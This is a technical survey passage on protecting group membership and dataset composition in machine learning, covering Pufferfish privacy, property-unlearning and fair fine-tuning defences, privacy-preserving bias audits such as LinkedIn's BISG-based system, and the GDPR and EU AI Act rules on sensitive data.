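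A guarantee can hide a group's share if it names that share as the secret. Kifer and Machanavajjhala introduced a framework for this in 2012, called Pufferfish. Its user lists the possible secrets, such as "the share is 70%" and "the share is 95%", and decides which pairs of them an attacker must not be able to tell apart. The user must also specify what the attacker might already believe about the data. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) describes these beliefs as probability distributions over possible datasets. A procedure A protects the two shares above if, for every such belief θ and every set S of possible outputs,

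Pr[A(data) ∈ S | share is 70%, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(data) ∈ S | share is 95%, θ] + δ

and the same holds with the two shares swapped. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, an attacker who at first considers the two shares equally likely can become at most 62% confident in either one. Ordinary differential privacy is a special case, as *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) explains. Its pairs are datasets that differ in one record, and the attacker may believe anything.

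*Attribute Privacy* applies this framework to group shares. It distinguishes a group's share of a dataset from its share of the population the data comes from. A hospital may not mind revealing how common a disease is in general, but may want to hide how many of its own patients have it. A company may want to hide the population share, because the kind of customer it targets reveals its marketing strategy.

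To protect the share in one dataset, the publisher of a statistic adds noise with variance

σ² = (c × Δ ÷ ε)² − V, where c = √(2 × ln(1.25 ÷ δ))

Δ is the largest difference the secret makes to the statistic's expected value. V is the variance the statistic already has because the records are a random sample. If the result is zero or negative, the statistic needs no noise.

Suppose the clinic wants to publish the average of the image feature described earlier, which averages 0.80 for community members and 0.30 for other people. The expected average is 0.775 if members make up 95% of the photographs and 0.65 if they make up 70%, so Δ is 0.125. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, c is 4.84 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.2. (V is tiny for 2,000 photographs.) If the feature always lies between 0 and 1, that is larger than its whole range, so the published average would be worthless.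 Protecting a single photograph would require noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.005, because one photograph can change the average by at most 1 ÷ 2,000.

The average needs so much noise because it reveals what the clinic wants to hide. A feature with the same average in both groups would need none. This kind of protection is therefore useful for statistics that have little to do with the group.

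The guarantee also depends on the clinic correctly estimating what the attacker believes. If the feature actually averages 0.90 for members, Δ is 0.15, and the clinic has added too little noise. An attacker who knows the true average can learn more than the guarantee allows.

Applying the method to a trained classifier is much harder, because the developer would have to work out how the group's share affects the whole training process. A general method exists, but it may require comparing exponentially many pairs of probability distributions. *Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (2023) develops more general ways to add noise, using the same definition of a protected share. *Attribute Privacy* suggests converting images into a few simple features first, but says this may not protect the whole process.

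### Changing the training data

The clinic could instead rebalance its photographs before training. If it trains the classifier on data with 70% members, the census share, an attacker who estimates the composition correctly will get 70% and learn nothing new. But with only 100 photographs of other people, the clinic could keep only 233 photographs of members, leaving 333 of its 2,000. To keep all 2,000, it would need another 714 photographs, with diagnoses, of people from outside the community.

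Copying the 100 photographs about eight times each would be cheaper but protect less, because the model would still learn from only 100 people outside the community. Its predictions for such people would remain erratic, which is one of the leaks Hartmann and colleagues identified. Repeating the photographs so often would probably also make those 100 patients easier to detect through membership inference.

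In one experiment, Naidu trained an income classifier on men's records alone, then trained it further on women's records mixed with some of the men's. This rebalancing reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 14.3 to 4.2 percentage points.

Another option is to alter the training images. Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons Learned*, tried this with gender classifiers trained on UTKFace, a public collection of about 23,000 faces. Their attack used a classifier's weights to predict whether its training faces were all White or all from other groups. Adding random noise to the training images reduced the attack's accuracy from 86.5% to 52%, but also lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 13 percentage points. Scattering black and white pixels over the images reduced the attack's accuracy almost as much, to 53%, and lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 4.4 points.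 The researchers didn't test an attacker who adds the same noise to the shadow models' training images, but they expect that such an attacker would do better.

### Property unlearning

Stock and colleagues also developed a defence called property unlearning, which changes the model after training. The owner first builds the attack by training 2,000 shadow models on each of two training-data compositions, and training a meta-classifier to infer the composition from a model's weights. The owner then adjusts the real model's weights in small steps until the meta-classifier assigns each composition a probability of 50%. If a step makes the meta-classifier more confident, the owner undoes it and tries a smaller one.

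Unlearning worked well against the attacker it was designed to defeat. Before unlearning, a meta-classifier could distinguish gender classifiers trained only on White faces from those trained only on non-White faces with 99.8% accuracy. Afterwards, it could no longer tell them apart, and the gender classifiers' accuracy had fallen only from 88.1% to 87.3%.

The defence failed against other attackers. The researchers tested it on classifiers of handwritten digits, where the attacker had to infer whether the training images contained noise. They applied the defence 15 times to each of 200 models, using a different meta-classifier each time, and then attacked the models with five new meta-classifiers of the same design. The new meta-classifiers' outputs averaged close to 50%, but they varied widely. Some still inferred the right answer for most or all of the models. Others gave wrong answers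 with high confidence because the defence had changed the models too much, and an attacker who realized this could reverse the answers.

Two meta-classifiers that attacked the same model relied on quite different weights, so blocking one leaves the other's evidence in place. This helps explain the failure. The researchers also used a standard technique to map the face models by how similar their weights were, without using any information about which faces each model was trained on. Distance from the centre of the map alone was enough to guess the training data correctly for 72% of the models. The researchers conclude that a dataset's composition affects so much of a network that removing every trace of it after training may be impossible without ruining the model.

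They also describe a less demanding idea from Ganju and colleagues. In many networks, the owner can double the weights leading into a layer and halve those leading out without changing any prediction. This might confuse an attacker who reads the weights, but it can't affect one who uses only the model's answers.

### Fair fine-tuning

If attackers exploit differences in how a model treats two groups, making the model fairer might also make it more private. Naidu proposed a defence based on this idea in June 2026, called fair fine-tuning. The developer takes a model trained mostly or entirely on one group and trains it further on the other group, with some of the original data mixed in so that it doesn't forget what it has learned. This extra training minimizes

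(loss on the main task) + λ × Δ_EO

Δ_EO, the equalized-odds gap, is the difference between the two groups in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger. λ sets the weight given to fairness.

Naidu offers a proof that the attacker's advantage in telling two candidate compositions apart is at most Δ_EO × W. W measures how much the group's share differs between the two candidates, calculated separately for positive and negative examples and then averaged.

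A numerical example illustrates the main step of the proof. Say the lesion classifier catches 90% of cancers in community members and 80% in other people, with the same false positive rate for both. If members have 95% of the cancers in a test set, it catches 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 89.5% of them. If members have 70%, it catches 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 87%. The 0.80 cancels in the subtraction, leaving 0.10 × 0.25, or 2.5 percentage points, which is the gap between the groups times the difference in members' share of the cancers. The same calculation applies to harmless lesions. For each kind of lesion, the gap between the groups is at most Δ_EO, so averaging over the two kinds gives the bound. If the classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly, the bound is zero.

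The table shows Naidu's main results, averaged over ten runs. Each model first learned from one group only.

| Task and attribute | Accuracy gap before | Accuracy gap after | Δ_EO before | Δ_EO after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 14.3% | 2.5% | 78.0% | 4.3% |
| Income, race | 15.3% | 3.7% | 78.6% | 5.5% |
| Reoffending, race | 2.0% | 3.4% | 37.5% | 15.4% |
| Credit, sex | 14.0% | 6.0% | 28.8% | 17.3% |
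| Age from faces, race | 7.1% | 5.5% | 17.7% | 15.5% |
| Occupation from biographies, sex | 5.2% | 0.9% | 9.1% | 8.3% |

The improvement for faces is small. The original gap was below Naidu's 10% threshold, but an attacker with 1,000 test faces from each group could detect it, and could still detect the remaining gap of 5.5 points.

Another problem is that the proof limits how much one model's rate of positive predictions differs between two test sets, whereas the attacker's advantage in Suri and Evans's game depends on how often the attacker guesses correctly. The advantage can be large even when that difference is small. Suppose every model trained on White faces is one percentage point more accurate on White faces, and every model trained on other faces is one point more accurate on those. The loss test uses only the sign of this gap, so an attacker who measures it precisely will always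 guess correctly. The advantage is then 1, the highest possible, although the gap is only 0.01.

Measuring such a small gap takes more queries, but they may be inexpensive. With 30,000 photographs from each group and an accuracy of around 80%, the standard error of the gap is 0.33 percentage points, so a one-point gap is clearly detectable. The attacker needs a new photograph for each query, since resubmitting the same one usually returns the same answer. Naidu reports the size of the gaps but not how often an attacker would guess correctly.

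The proof also assumes that the predicted condition is equally common in both datasets. The lesion classifier in the first section satisfied equalized odds, so its bound is zero. But it flagged 22% of members' photographs and 13.5% of other people's, a difference of 8.5 points, because cancer was twice as common in members' photographs. Naidu acknowledges that unequal rates of the condition can leave a gap in accuracy, but they also invalidate the bound on positive predictions.

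When Naidu raised λ to 5 for the income classifier, Δ_EO fell to 1.3%, but the accuracy gap rose to 10.8% and exceeded the supposed limit in eight of ten runs. In law school records, where 85% of White students and 52% of other students passed the bar exam, the defence reduced the gap only from 49.8% to 25.2%.

Most of the benefit may come from the additional data rather than from the fairness penalty. For income and sex, the accuracy gap fell to 4.2% without the penalty and to 2.5% with it. The penalty reduced Δ_EO more, from 20.6% to 4.3%. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on men's records from 79.6% to 75.7% and, in the test on race, accuracy on White people's records from 79.7% to 71.1%.

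Naidu didn't test the defence against meta-classifiers, but expects it to weaken them because it removes differences in how the model treats each group. That seems optimistic if the attacker can read the model's weights. Stock and colleagues' meta-classifier was almost always right about whether a model had learned from White faces, on the same face collection where Naidu considers the leak undetectable. Their models were smaller than Naidu's and predicted gender rather than age, so the comparison isn't exact. Suri and colleagues' black-box attack, which compares a model's predictions with those of shadow models, would be another demanding test. *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) also cites Suri and colleagues' study as evidence that fairness training can make a dataset's composition easier to infer.

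### Fairness and guesses about individuals

Fairness has a clearer connection with attribute inference when the attacker sees only a model's answers. If a classifier says yes equally often for both groups, its yes or no reveals nothing about which group a person belongs to. In the paper on group fairness, Aalmoes and colleagues prove that the best possible accuracy for such an attacker, averaged over the two groups, is

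½ × (1 + difference in the rate of positive predictions)

The lesion classifier flags 22% of members' photographs and 13.5% of other people's, so if the two groups were equally common, someone guessing membership from its output could be right ½ × 1.085, or 54%, of the time. Under statistical parity this would fall to 50%, the same as random guessing. Equalized odds doesn't provide this protection, because the classifier already satisfies equalized odds and still leaks membership. But statistical parity would be a bad rule for this classifier, since cancer is twice as common in members' photographs. To flag both groups at the same rate, the classifier would have to miss more cancers among members or raise more false alarms for other people.

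The experimental results mostly match the theory. Before fairness training, the attack by Aalmoes and colleagues inferred race with 61% accuracy and sex with 79% accuracy from the output of a network that predicted age from faces. They report that training a network to hide the attribute from an adversary brought the attack's accuracy close to 50% on every dataset they used. Another method, which enforces statistical parity directly, did the same but lowered the model's accuracy by 15% on census records and by 5% on medical records.

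In an earlier study, *DIKAIOS*, Aalmoes and colleagues attacked models trained on five tabular datasets, with and without fairness training, and varied the minority's share of the data. The results were less encouraging, because fairness training sometimes lowered the attack's success and sometimes raised it, with no consistent pattern across datasets. One reason may be the choice of fairness criterion, since one of the two methods they tested aimed to treat people with the same true label equally, as equalized odds does.

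*DIKAIOS* also shows how a poor attack can make a model look safe. If 90% of the people in a dataset are White, an attacker who guesses the more likely race for each person may answer "White" every time, which gives an average accuracy of 50% over the two groups. Aalmoes and colleagues adjusted the attack's cut-off for this imbalance, and accuracy on census records rose from 50% to 60%. Developers should make the same adjustment when they test a protection.

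Statistical parity protects only the model's outputs. An attacker with white-box access can still infer race from the model's internal features, as Song and Shmatikov did, and anyone with a portrait can guess race from the picture. Fairness training can also make membership inference against small groups easier, as Chang and Shokri found.

### Comparing the protections

The table includes three protections from earlier sections: secure aggregation, erasing an attribute from a model's features, and PriSampler, which changes the mix of images a generator produces.

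| Protection | Attribute inference | Property inference | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | None once the model is finished | Hides one participant's share from the server, if participation is steady | None once the model is finished |
| Differential privacy per photograph | Limits what a person's own photograph reveals, but not guesses from general patterns | Little or none | Strong if ε is small |
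| Differential privacy per participant | Limits what a participant's data reveal, but not guesses from general patterns | Hides one participant's share, at a high cost with few participants | Strong if ε is small |
| Attribute privacy | No guarantee for individuals | Strong for simple statistics, if the assumptions hold | No guarantee |
| Rebalancing | Probably little | Hides the original share if the mix of people really changes | May worsen the risk for copied photographs |
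| Property unlearning | No test | Stops the attacker it was built for, but not all others | No test |
| Fair fine-tuning | No test | Shrinks accuracy gaps, with no test against stronger attacks | No test |
| Statistical parity | Stops guesses from yes-or-no answers, but not from inner features | Unclear | Fairness training can raise the risk for small groups |
| Erasing the attribute from features | Partial | No test | Almost none in chest X-ray models |
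| PriSampler | Not its purpose | Hides the share in generated images while the owner controls sampling | Not its purpose |

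## Measuring bias without exposing who belongs to which group

Most of the protections in the previous section are meant to make group membership harder to infer. But checking whether a classifier treats two groups equally requires some knowledge of who belongs to each. Suppose the clinic tests its classifier on 2,000 new photographs, which include 380 cancers in community members and 10 in other people. The classifier misses 38 of the 380 (10%) and 2 of the 10 (20%). Its overall miss rate is 10.3%, so without any information about group membership, the clinic could not tell that the rate was twice as high for non-members.

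To find this gap, someone has to know the ethnicity of the 390 patients with cancer. But a list of patients by ethnicity is what a hostile official would most want. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that the risk grows with the amount of sensitive data and how long someone keeps it. One compromise is to let a small team hold the list and share only the results, but the results can also leak information.

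### How a fairness score reveals one person's group

Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2023), in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, study institutions, such as lenders, whose model developers may not see customers' race. A compliance team holds the labels. The developers submit a model, and the team tells them its statistical parity gap:

gap = (share of the larger group that gets a yes) − (share of the smaller group that gets a yes)

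Suppose the team holds labels for 900 people in one group and 100 in the other. To learn one customer's group, a developer submits a model that outputs yes for that customer and no for everyone else. The measured gap between the groups' yes rates is 1/900, or +0.11 percentage points, if the customer belongs to the larger group, and −1/100, or −1 percentage point, if the customer belongs to the smaller one. The answer reveals the customer's group and the sizes of both groups, so the query is also a perfect property inference attack.

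If the compliance team rejects such an odd model, the developer can instead submit two ordinary models that agree on everyone except the target, and subtract one gap from the other. The difference is again 1/900 or 1/100 in size, and its sign shows the group. Withholding the sign of each gap doesn't protect the customer in the one-person query, because the size alone reveals the group. Reporting only the sign doesn't protect the customer either. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes audits that return only comparisons between groups, but their purpose is to stop an auditor from copying the model, not to protect people's labels.

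Asking about one customer at a time takes about as many queries as there are customers. Developers can identify everyone's group with fewer queries by using compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. Each gap is a sum of the model's outputs, with a weight of 1/900 for people in the larger group and −1/100 for people in the smaller one. The developers calculate what each gap would be if everyone had the weight 1/900, then subtract the real gap. The remainder depends only on the 100 people in the smaller group. The developers then search for the list of 1,000 numbers, one per customer, that fits all the remainders and has the smallest sum of absolute values. This list tends to be zero for everyone in the larger group.

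The number of queries needed grows roughly as N log(n/N), where N is the size of the smaller group and n is the total. For 100 people out of 1,000, this is about 230, multiplied by a constant that the formula doesn't specify. In Hamman and colleagues' tests on census records, where about 10% of the people were Black and the rest White, 40 queries identified the race of all 100 people in one test set, and 400 identified the race of all 1,000 in another. The researchers made the models by changing each of one income model's predicted probabilities by a random amount of up to 0.1. The models would not have looked suspicious, because their average accuracy was still about 86%.

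### Noise matched to the data

The compliance team can add random noise to its answers. Only the group labels need protection, so differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one person's label. The standard method adds enough noise for the worst possible dataset. If a group had only two people, relabelling one person could change the gap by about 50 points. At ε = 5, this method typically makes an answer wrong by about 7 points, even if the smaller group has 100 people and relabelling one of them changes the gap by at most 1.1 points.

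The team can't simply set the noise for the real dataset, because the amount of noise would then reveal something about the labels. *Smooth sensitivity* is a compromise. It considers every possible dataset but gives less weight to those that differ from the real one in more labels. Shrinking a group from 100 people to two takes 98 changes, so the worst case hardly counts. For a single query, Hamman and colleagues prove that the smooth sensitivity is the larger of

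1/(N₁ + 1) + 1/N₀ and e^(−ε(N₀ − 2)/6) × (1/2 + 1/(n − 1))

where N₀ is the size of the smaller group and N₁ the size of the larger one. The team multiplies this by 6/ε and by a random number from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with unusually heavy tails. The table applies the formula to 1,000 people. "Typical noise" is the size that the noise exceeds half the time.

| People in the smaller group | Most one person can change the gap | Typical noise, ε = 5 | Typical noise, ε = 1 |
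|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.5 points | 0.6 points | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 1.1 points | 1.3 points | 6.7 points |
| 30 | 3.4 points | 4.1 points | 21 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 12 points | 79 points |

With 100 people in the smaller group and ε = 5, the noise is large enough to obscure one person's effect but small compared with a ten-point disparity. It is also smaller than the sampling error, which is about 4 points if 20% of each group gets a yes. With only ten people in the group, one person can account for a ten-point gap, so no amount of noise can hide that person and leave the disparity visible. The standard method would add less noise in that case.

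An ε of 5 is formally a weak guarantee, since it lets one label change the probability of an answer by a factor of up to 148. For one query about groups of 900 and 100, however, the actual factor is at most about 2.3. A developer who initially thinks a customer has a 10% chance of belonging to the smaller group could raise that estimate to at most about 20% after seeing the answer. But the noise has heavy tails, so about one answer in 12 is wrong by more than ten points.

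More queries require more noise. If the team answers ten queries with a total ε of 5, the typical noise in each answer rises from 1.3 to 13 points, so the method suits a few final checks better than constant testing during development. Hamman and colleagues' formula is a safer guide than their experimental results, which show much smaller errors. For 40 queries about 100 people at ε = 100, they report an average error of 0.07 points, but the formula gives typical noise of about 27 points.

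### Computing on encrypted labels

Cryptography can remove the need for a team that sees the labels. In *Blind Justice*, Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) describe a system with a company, its users and a regulator. Each user splits their label into two random-looking numbers and sends one to the company and the other to the regulator. The two numbers add up to the label in the same wrap-around arithmetic that secure aggregation uses, but neither number alone reveals anything about the label.

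The company and the regulator then run a protocol that computes with the split labels without reassembling them. During certification, the company sees the model, and the regulator sees only the users' other data. Both learn whether the model meets the fairness criterion without learning anyone's label. In tests on five datasets of 512 to 65,536 people, certification took less than a second. Training a fair model this way took 1 to 111 minutes on a laptop, and the model's accuracy was within 4 percentage points of that achieved by a standard fair-training method.

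Those were simple models with at most 62 input features, and running a large image network under encryption would be much slower. The ten clinics could avoid this slowdown because each already knows its own patients. Each clinic would run the classifier without encryption, count its cancers and missed cancers in each group, and use secure aggregation to add these counts to the other clinics'. The server could then compute each group's miss rate across the whole federation without receiving any one clinic's counts.

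Kilbertus and colleagues assume that the company and the regulator follow the protocol and don't collude. If they pooled their numbers, they could recover every label. Encryption also doesn't hide what can be inferred from the result. If the protocol returned an exact gap, a query about one person would still reveal that person's label. A yes-or-no certificate reveals much less, but a company that could request unlimited certificates might still learn something from them.

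### Randomizing reports on each phone

In federated learning across phones, owners may not want to tell the server their ethnicity. *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure* (Juarez and Korolova, 2022) proposes that each phone randomize its report before sending it.

Suppose each phone reports its owner's true group with 75% probability and the other group otherwise, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. If 10% of owners belong to the community, 30% of phones will report membership (0.10 × 75% + 0.90 × 25%). The server can recover the true share by correcting for the randomness, since (0.30 − 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.25) = 10%. But only a quarter of the phones that report membership belong to members, so any owner whose phone reports membership can plausibly deny it.

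The phone also has to randomize the model's accuracy on its owner's data, because low accuracy can hint at group membership if the model works badly for one group. Randomizing group and accuracy separately would destroy the connection between them, which the server is meant to measure. A phone that reports the wrong group therefore replaces its accuracy with zero, on a scale from −1 to 1, before randomizing it. Accuracies sent under the wrong group then cancel out on average.

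The table shows the smallest ε that keeps the error in the measured gap within a limit 99% of the time, using the better of the paper's two methods.

| Number of phones | Error of at most 10 points | Error of at most 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.86 | 17.89 |
| 1 million | 0.63 | 6.32 |
| 10 million | 0.21 | 1.86 |
| 100 million | 0.07 | 0.63 |

These figures are conservative, and some phone federations have hundreds of millions of participants. But the method works worst for the smallest communities, because the error grows quickly for groups that make up less than 1% of owners.

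### Releasing one protected dataset

An outside auditor usually has neither the labels nor the company's data. The auditor can submit test cases to the model, but those cases may not resemble the people the model serves. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained an income classifier on census data from California, where its statistical parity gap between men and women was 1 point. When they measured the gap using people from another state, their estimate was off by about 13 points on average.

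In their alternative, the company runs the model on its own test data and releases a protected copy of each person's group, true label and prediction. To make this copy, the company either randomizes every column or generates artificial records that preserve the relationships between the three columns. The auditor gets one release and can't submit carefully chosen models, which rules out the subtraction attack. The bias estimates were more accurate than those from an auditor who made up test cases at random. However, most of the tests used ε = 10, which allows one person's record to change the probability of a given release by a factor of up to about 22,000, and stronger privacy made the estimates less accurate. The auditor also has to trust the company to use its real data and model.

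To audit the lesion classifier this way, the clinic could publish eight noisy counts, one for each combination of two groups, two diagnoses and two predictions, without releasing any photographs. At ε = 1, each count would typically be off by about one, which hardly matters for the 380 cancers in community members. For the ten cancers in other people, the noise would add an error of about 12 percentage points to the miss rate, roughly the same as the sampling error from having only ten cases. Even an audit with no privacy protection would therefore be unreliable for this group.

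The clinic's competitor would also learn from the eight counts that about 95% of the patients belong to the community. Differential privacy for each patient doesn't hide that share, and an accurate audit dataset has to preserve it for the auditor to learn how many people each error rate is based on.

### Guessing group membership

An organization without group labels can estimate them. The standard method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses Bayes' rule to combine a person's surname and address, as in the earlier example of the woman who moved to another block. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) extends the method to surnames missing from the census list.

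According to *STRATA* (2025), BISG is wrong for 15.1% of Florida voters. Even a lower error rate can badly distort a fairness measurement. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 10% of a group of 900 people and 20% of a group of 100, and a proxy puts 90% of each group in the right category. The proxy assigns 180 people to the smaller group, but only 90 of them belong there. The model wrongly rejects 15% of those 180 people, compared with 10.1% of everyone else, so the measured gap is 4.9 points instead of 10.

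*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows more generally that such errors mix the groups' results and pull estimates towards the majority's, even when the proxy is accurate overall. But real errors aren't random, and BISG often labels people from minorities as White if they live in affluent areas. If affluent people are also rejected less often, leaving them out of the minority's results raises its measured rejection rate and can exaggerate the gap. Xin and colleagues compared BISG with self-reported race, using voters and car insurance prices in North Carolina, and found that the proxy could make disparities look smaller or larger. *STRATA* cites a study of small-business lending by Greenwald and colleagues, in which proxy errors distorted approval gaps by up to 43%.

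*Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) also points out that when race is estimated from surnames, a woman who takes her husband's surname gets an estimate that reflects his race. The resulting bias depends on how common surnames taken from husbands are, how much they change the estimates, and how much the outcomes of women who take them differ from those of other women of their race.

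An auditor can't tell how large these errors are without true labels for at least some people. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) describes a more cautious approach, which combines a company's records with separate public data and calculates the range of gaps consistent with both, rather than a single figure.

An audit of an image model could use the photograph itself as a proxy for group membership by running a race classifier on every picture. But poor lighting might cause both the classifier to mislabel a face and the model under test to fail on it, and the audit would then count the failure under the wrong group. Classifying every customer's face by race is also large-scale attribute inference, whatever its purpose. Labels from human annotators avoid the need for a classifier but are still guesses. *FairLens* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, takes its race labels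 from the annotations in UTKFace.

### LinkedIn's system

LinkedIn uses BISG to test its ranking systems for racial bias. Only about 6% of its US members have volunteered their race or ethnicity, which is too few for general use. Osoba and colleagues designed the testing system so that no team sees both a member's estimated race and the model's results for that member.

The system doesn't assign anyone to a group. A member with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a person in the average for Black members and 0.3 across the other groups. The average for each group is

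(sum of probability × result) ÷ (sum of probabilities)

LinkedIn's responsible AI team holds the probabilities, and a product team holds the results. Both encrypt the members' identifiers, so they can match their records without seeing whose they are. The product team also encrypts the results so that the responsible AI team can multiply them by the probabilities and add up the products without reading them. For each group, the responsible AI team multiplies this sum and the sum of the probabilities by the same random number and sends both back. The product team decrypts them and divides the first by the second. The random number cancels out, so the product team learns the group's average but not its size.

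LinkedIn's system randomizes members' self-reported race before using it, with an ε of 4.5. This protection is weak on its own because it leaves about 95% of the reports unchanged. So the company also deletes the member-level data after each run, sets minimum group sizes, and prohibits certain measurements to prevent subtraction attacks.

In one test, a system that ranks members showed no significant bias against Black, Hispanic and Native American members taken together. In another, the quality of recommendations didn't differ significantly among six racial categories. These results don't rule out bias, since a proxy can make a real gap look too small to be significant. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites earlier work that found this kind of weighted average underestimates disparities when the errors in estimated race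 are correlated with the outcome. The recommendation test also covered only part of LinkedIn's US membership, and every group scored below 80% of the overall average, probably because the members tested weren't typical.

Airbnb uses outside organizations to estimate guests' race and measure gaps in how often their bookings are accepted. Meta uses BISG to measure who sees certain advertisements and adds noise to the totals.

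### Benchmarks built with consent

Developers can also test an image model on people who have agreed to take part. Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants reported their own ancestry, age, pronouns and skin tone, according to Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. They were paid and can withdraw their pictures later, but withdrawal can't undo what others have already built with them, as Hutiri and Hoag (2025) note in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*. The terms of use forbid inferring anyone's race or ethnicity, and forbid training models on the pictures except to detect or reduce bias.

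Detailed labels can help explain a disparity as well as measure it. Models that detect people were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE, but more accurate for lighter skin on *FACET* (2023), a set of 32,000 images in which annotators judged skin tone by eye. For one of the models, Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference by skin tone in the FHIBE pictures that showed most of the body, so the disparity probably came mainly from pictures in which something hid part of the person.

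FHIBE is too small to measure bias in many narrow groups. Dividing it by age, pronouns, skin tone and 20 regions of ancestry produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images. If a model fails on 10% of a group's images, an estimate of that rate from nine independent images has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and the error is larger if several images show the same person. More data would be expensive, since collecting the existing images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost another $450,000, not counting the researchers' time.

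The pictures are also easier than many real ones, because people tend to stand close to the camera and near the centre of the frame. About 45% of the images come from Africa and only 4% from Europe. The project excluded residents of mainland China and four US states, including California.

A benchmark measures how a model treats the people in the benchmark, so it can't reveal the composition of a private training set or how well the model serves a particular clinic's patients. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of one kind of cancer and 60% of another, whatever the patient's ethnicity. If the two kinds are equally common in each benchmark group, the classifier will catch 75% of cancers in both groups and appear fair. But if the easier kind makes up 80% of cancers in community members at the clinic and 40% in other patients, it will catch 84% of cancers in community members and 72% in the others.

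The clinic could ask its own patients to volunteer for a test set. To estimate a miss rate of about 20% with a standard error of 5 percentage points, it would need 64 cancers in people from outside the community. If 10% of their photographs show cancer, that means about 640 photographs, but only 100 in every 2,000 of the clinic's photographs are of people from outside the community. The other nine clinics have 17,100 such photographs between them, so an encrypted count across the federation would be far more precise. However, it would mostly measure how well the classifier works with the other clinics' patients and cameras.

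## What the law allows developers to collect and infer

Counting missed cancers by ethnicity requires records of patients' ethnicity, and the law may restrict who can make them. If the ten clinics are in the European Union, they must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 9 bans collecting, storing, analysing or otherwise processing health data or personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", unless one of ten exceptions applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, medical care and, where another law provides for it, research or a substantial public interest.

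### Photographs and guesses

A portrait usually gives some indication of a person's ethnicity, so a literal reading of Article 9 would cover nearly every photograph of a face. The GDPR's preamble offers some support for a narrower reading, because under it a photograph is biometric data only if someone processes it with technical means that can identify the person uniquely. But that doesn't settle whether an ordinary portrait "reveals" ethnic origin. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, considered the purpose of processing in its 2019 guidelines on video surveillance. It said that Article 9 doesn't always cover ordinary footage, but does if someone uses the footage to deduce a sensitive characteristic.

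The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2022, when it held that Article 9 applies to publishing the name of an official's partner because the name can reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that Article 9's ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company wanted it. Article 9 therefore probably still applies when an organization estimates ethnicity from surnames or faces instead of asking people.

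The clinic's photographs fall under Article 9 anyway, because pictures of patients' moles are health data. The ethnic composition of the dataset usually doesn't, because the GDPR protects information about identifiable people, and "95% of the patients belong to the community" doesn't identify anyone. Property inference is therefore mostly outside the GDPR, except when the dataset covers so few people that a percentage describes a particular person, as with data from one family's phone.

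### When a model is personal data

A trained model may itself count as personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. It considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about the people it was trained on, or of obtaining such data by querying it, is insignificant. The assessment has to consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and the Board mentions membership and attribute inference among the attacks to test. In July 2024, Hamburg's privacy authority had argued that large language models don't store personal data. The Board's opinion guides national authorities but doesn't bind the courts.

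A low average risk may not satisfy this test. Knolle and colleagues found models that were safe for most patients but almost always revealed that a few were in the training data. A lesion classifier could disclose that those few had been patients at the clinic. An attacker would need the patient's photograph first, but a relative or another hospital might well have it.

If the classifier is personal data, the clinic needs a legal ground for publishing it. If it is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it, even if a competitor can use it to work out the community's share.

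### The exception for testing bias

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their datasets for bias and correct it, a duty that *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) describes as new. This gave developers a reason to collect the data that Article 9 of the GDPR restricts, so Article 10(5) of the Act allowed them to use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions.

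An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced that article with a broader exception, Article 4a. The six conditions remain, and the table applies them to the clinic.

| Condition | What it would mean for the clinic |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job | It must explain why artificial photographs, for example, wouldn't reveal errors on its own patients |
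| Limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures | It stores ethnicity under codes instead of names, and can't use it for marketing |
| Strict, documented control of access | Only authorized staff with a duty of confidentiality can see it |
| No other party receives or accesses the data | The other nine clinics can't see it, and an outside auditor probably can't either |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | It may have to collect ethnicity again to test a later version |
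| Written reasons why the use was strictly necessary | It adds these to the records the GDPR already requires |

The ban on access by others favours methods that compute on encrypted labels, though nobody has settled whether sending an encrypted share of a label counts as transmitting the label. The deletion rule is awkward because a model's fairness can change whenever a developer retrains it.

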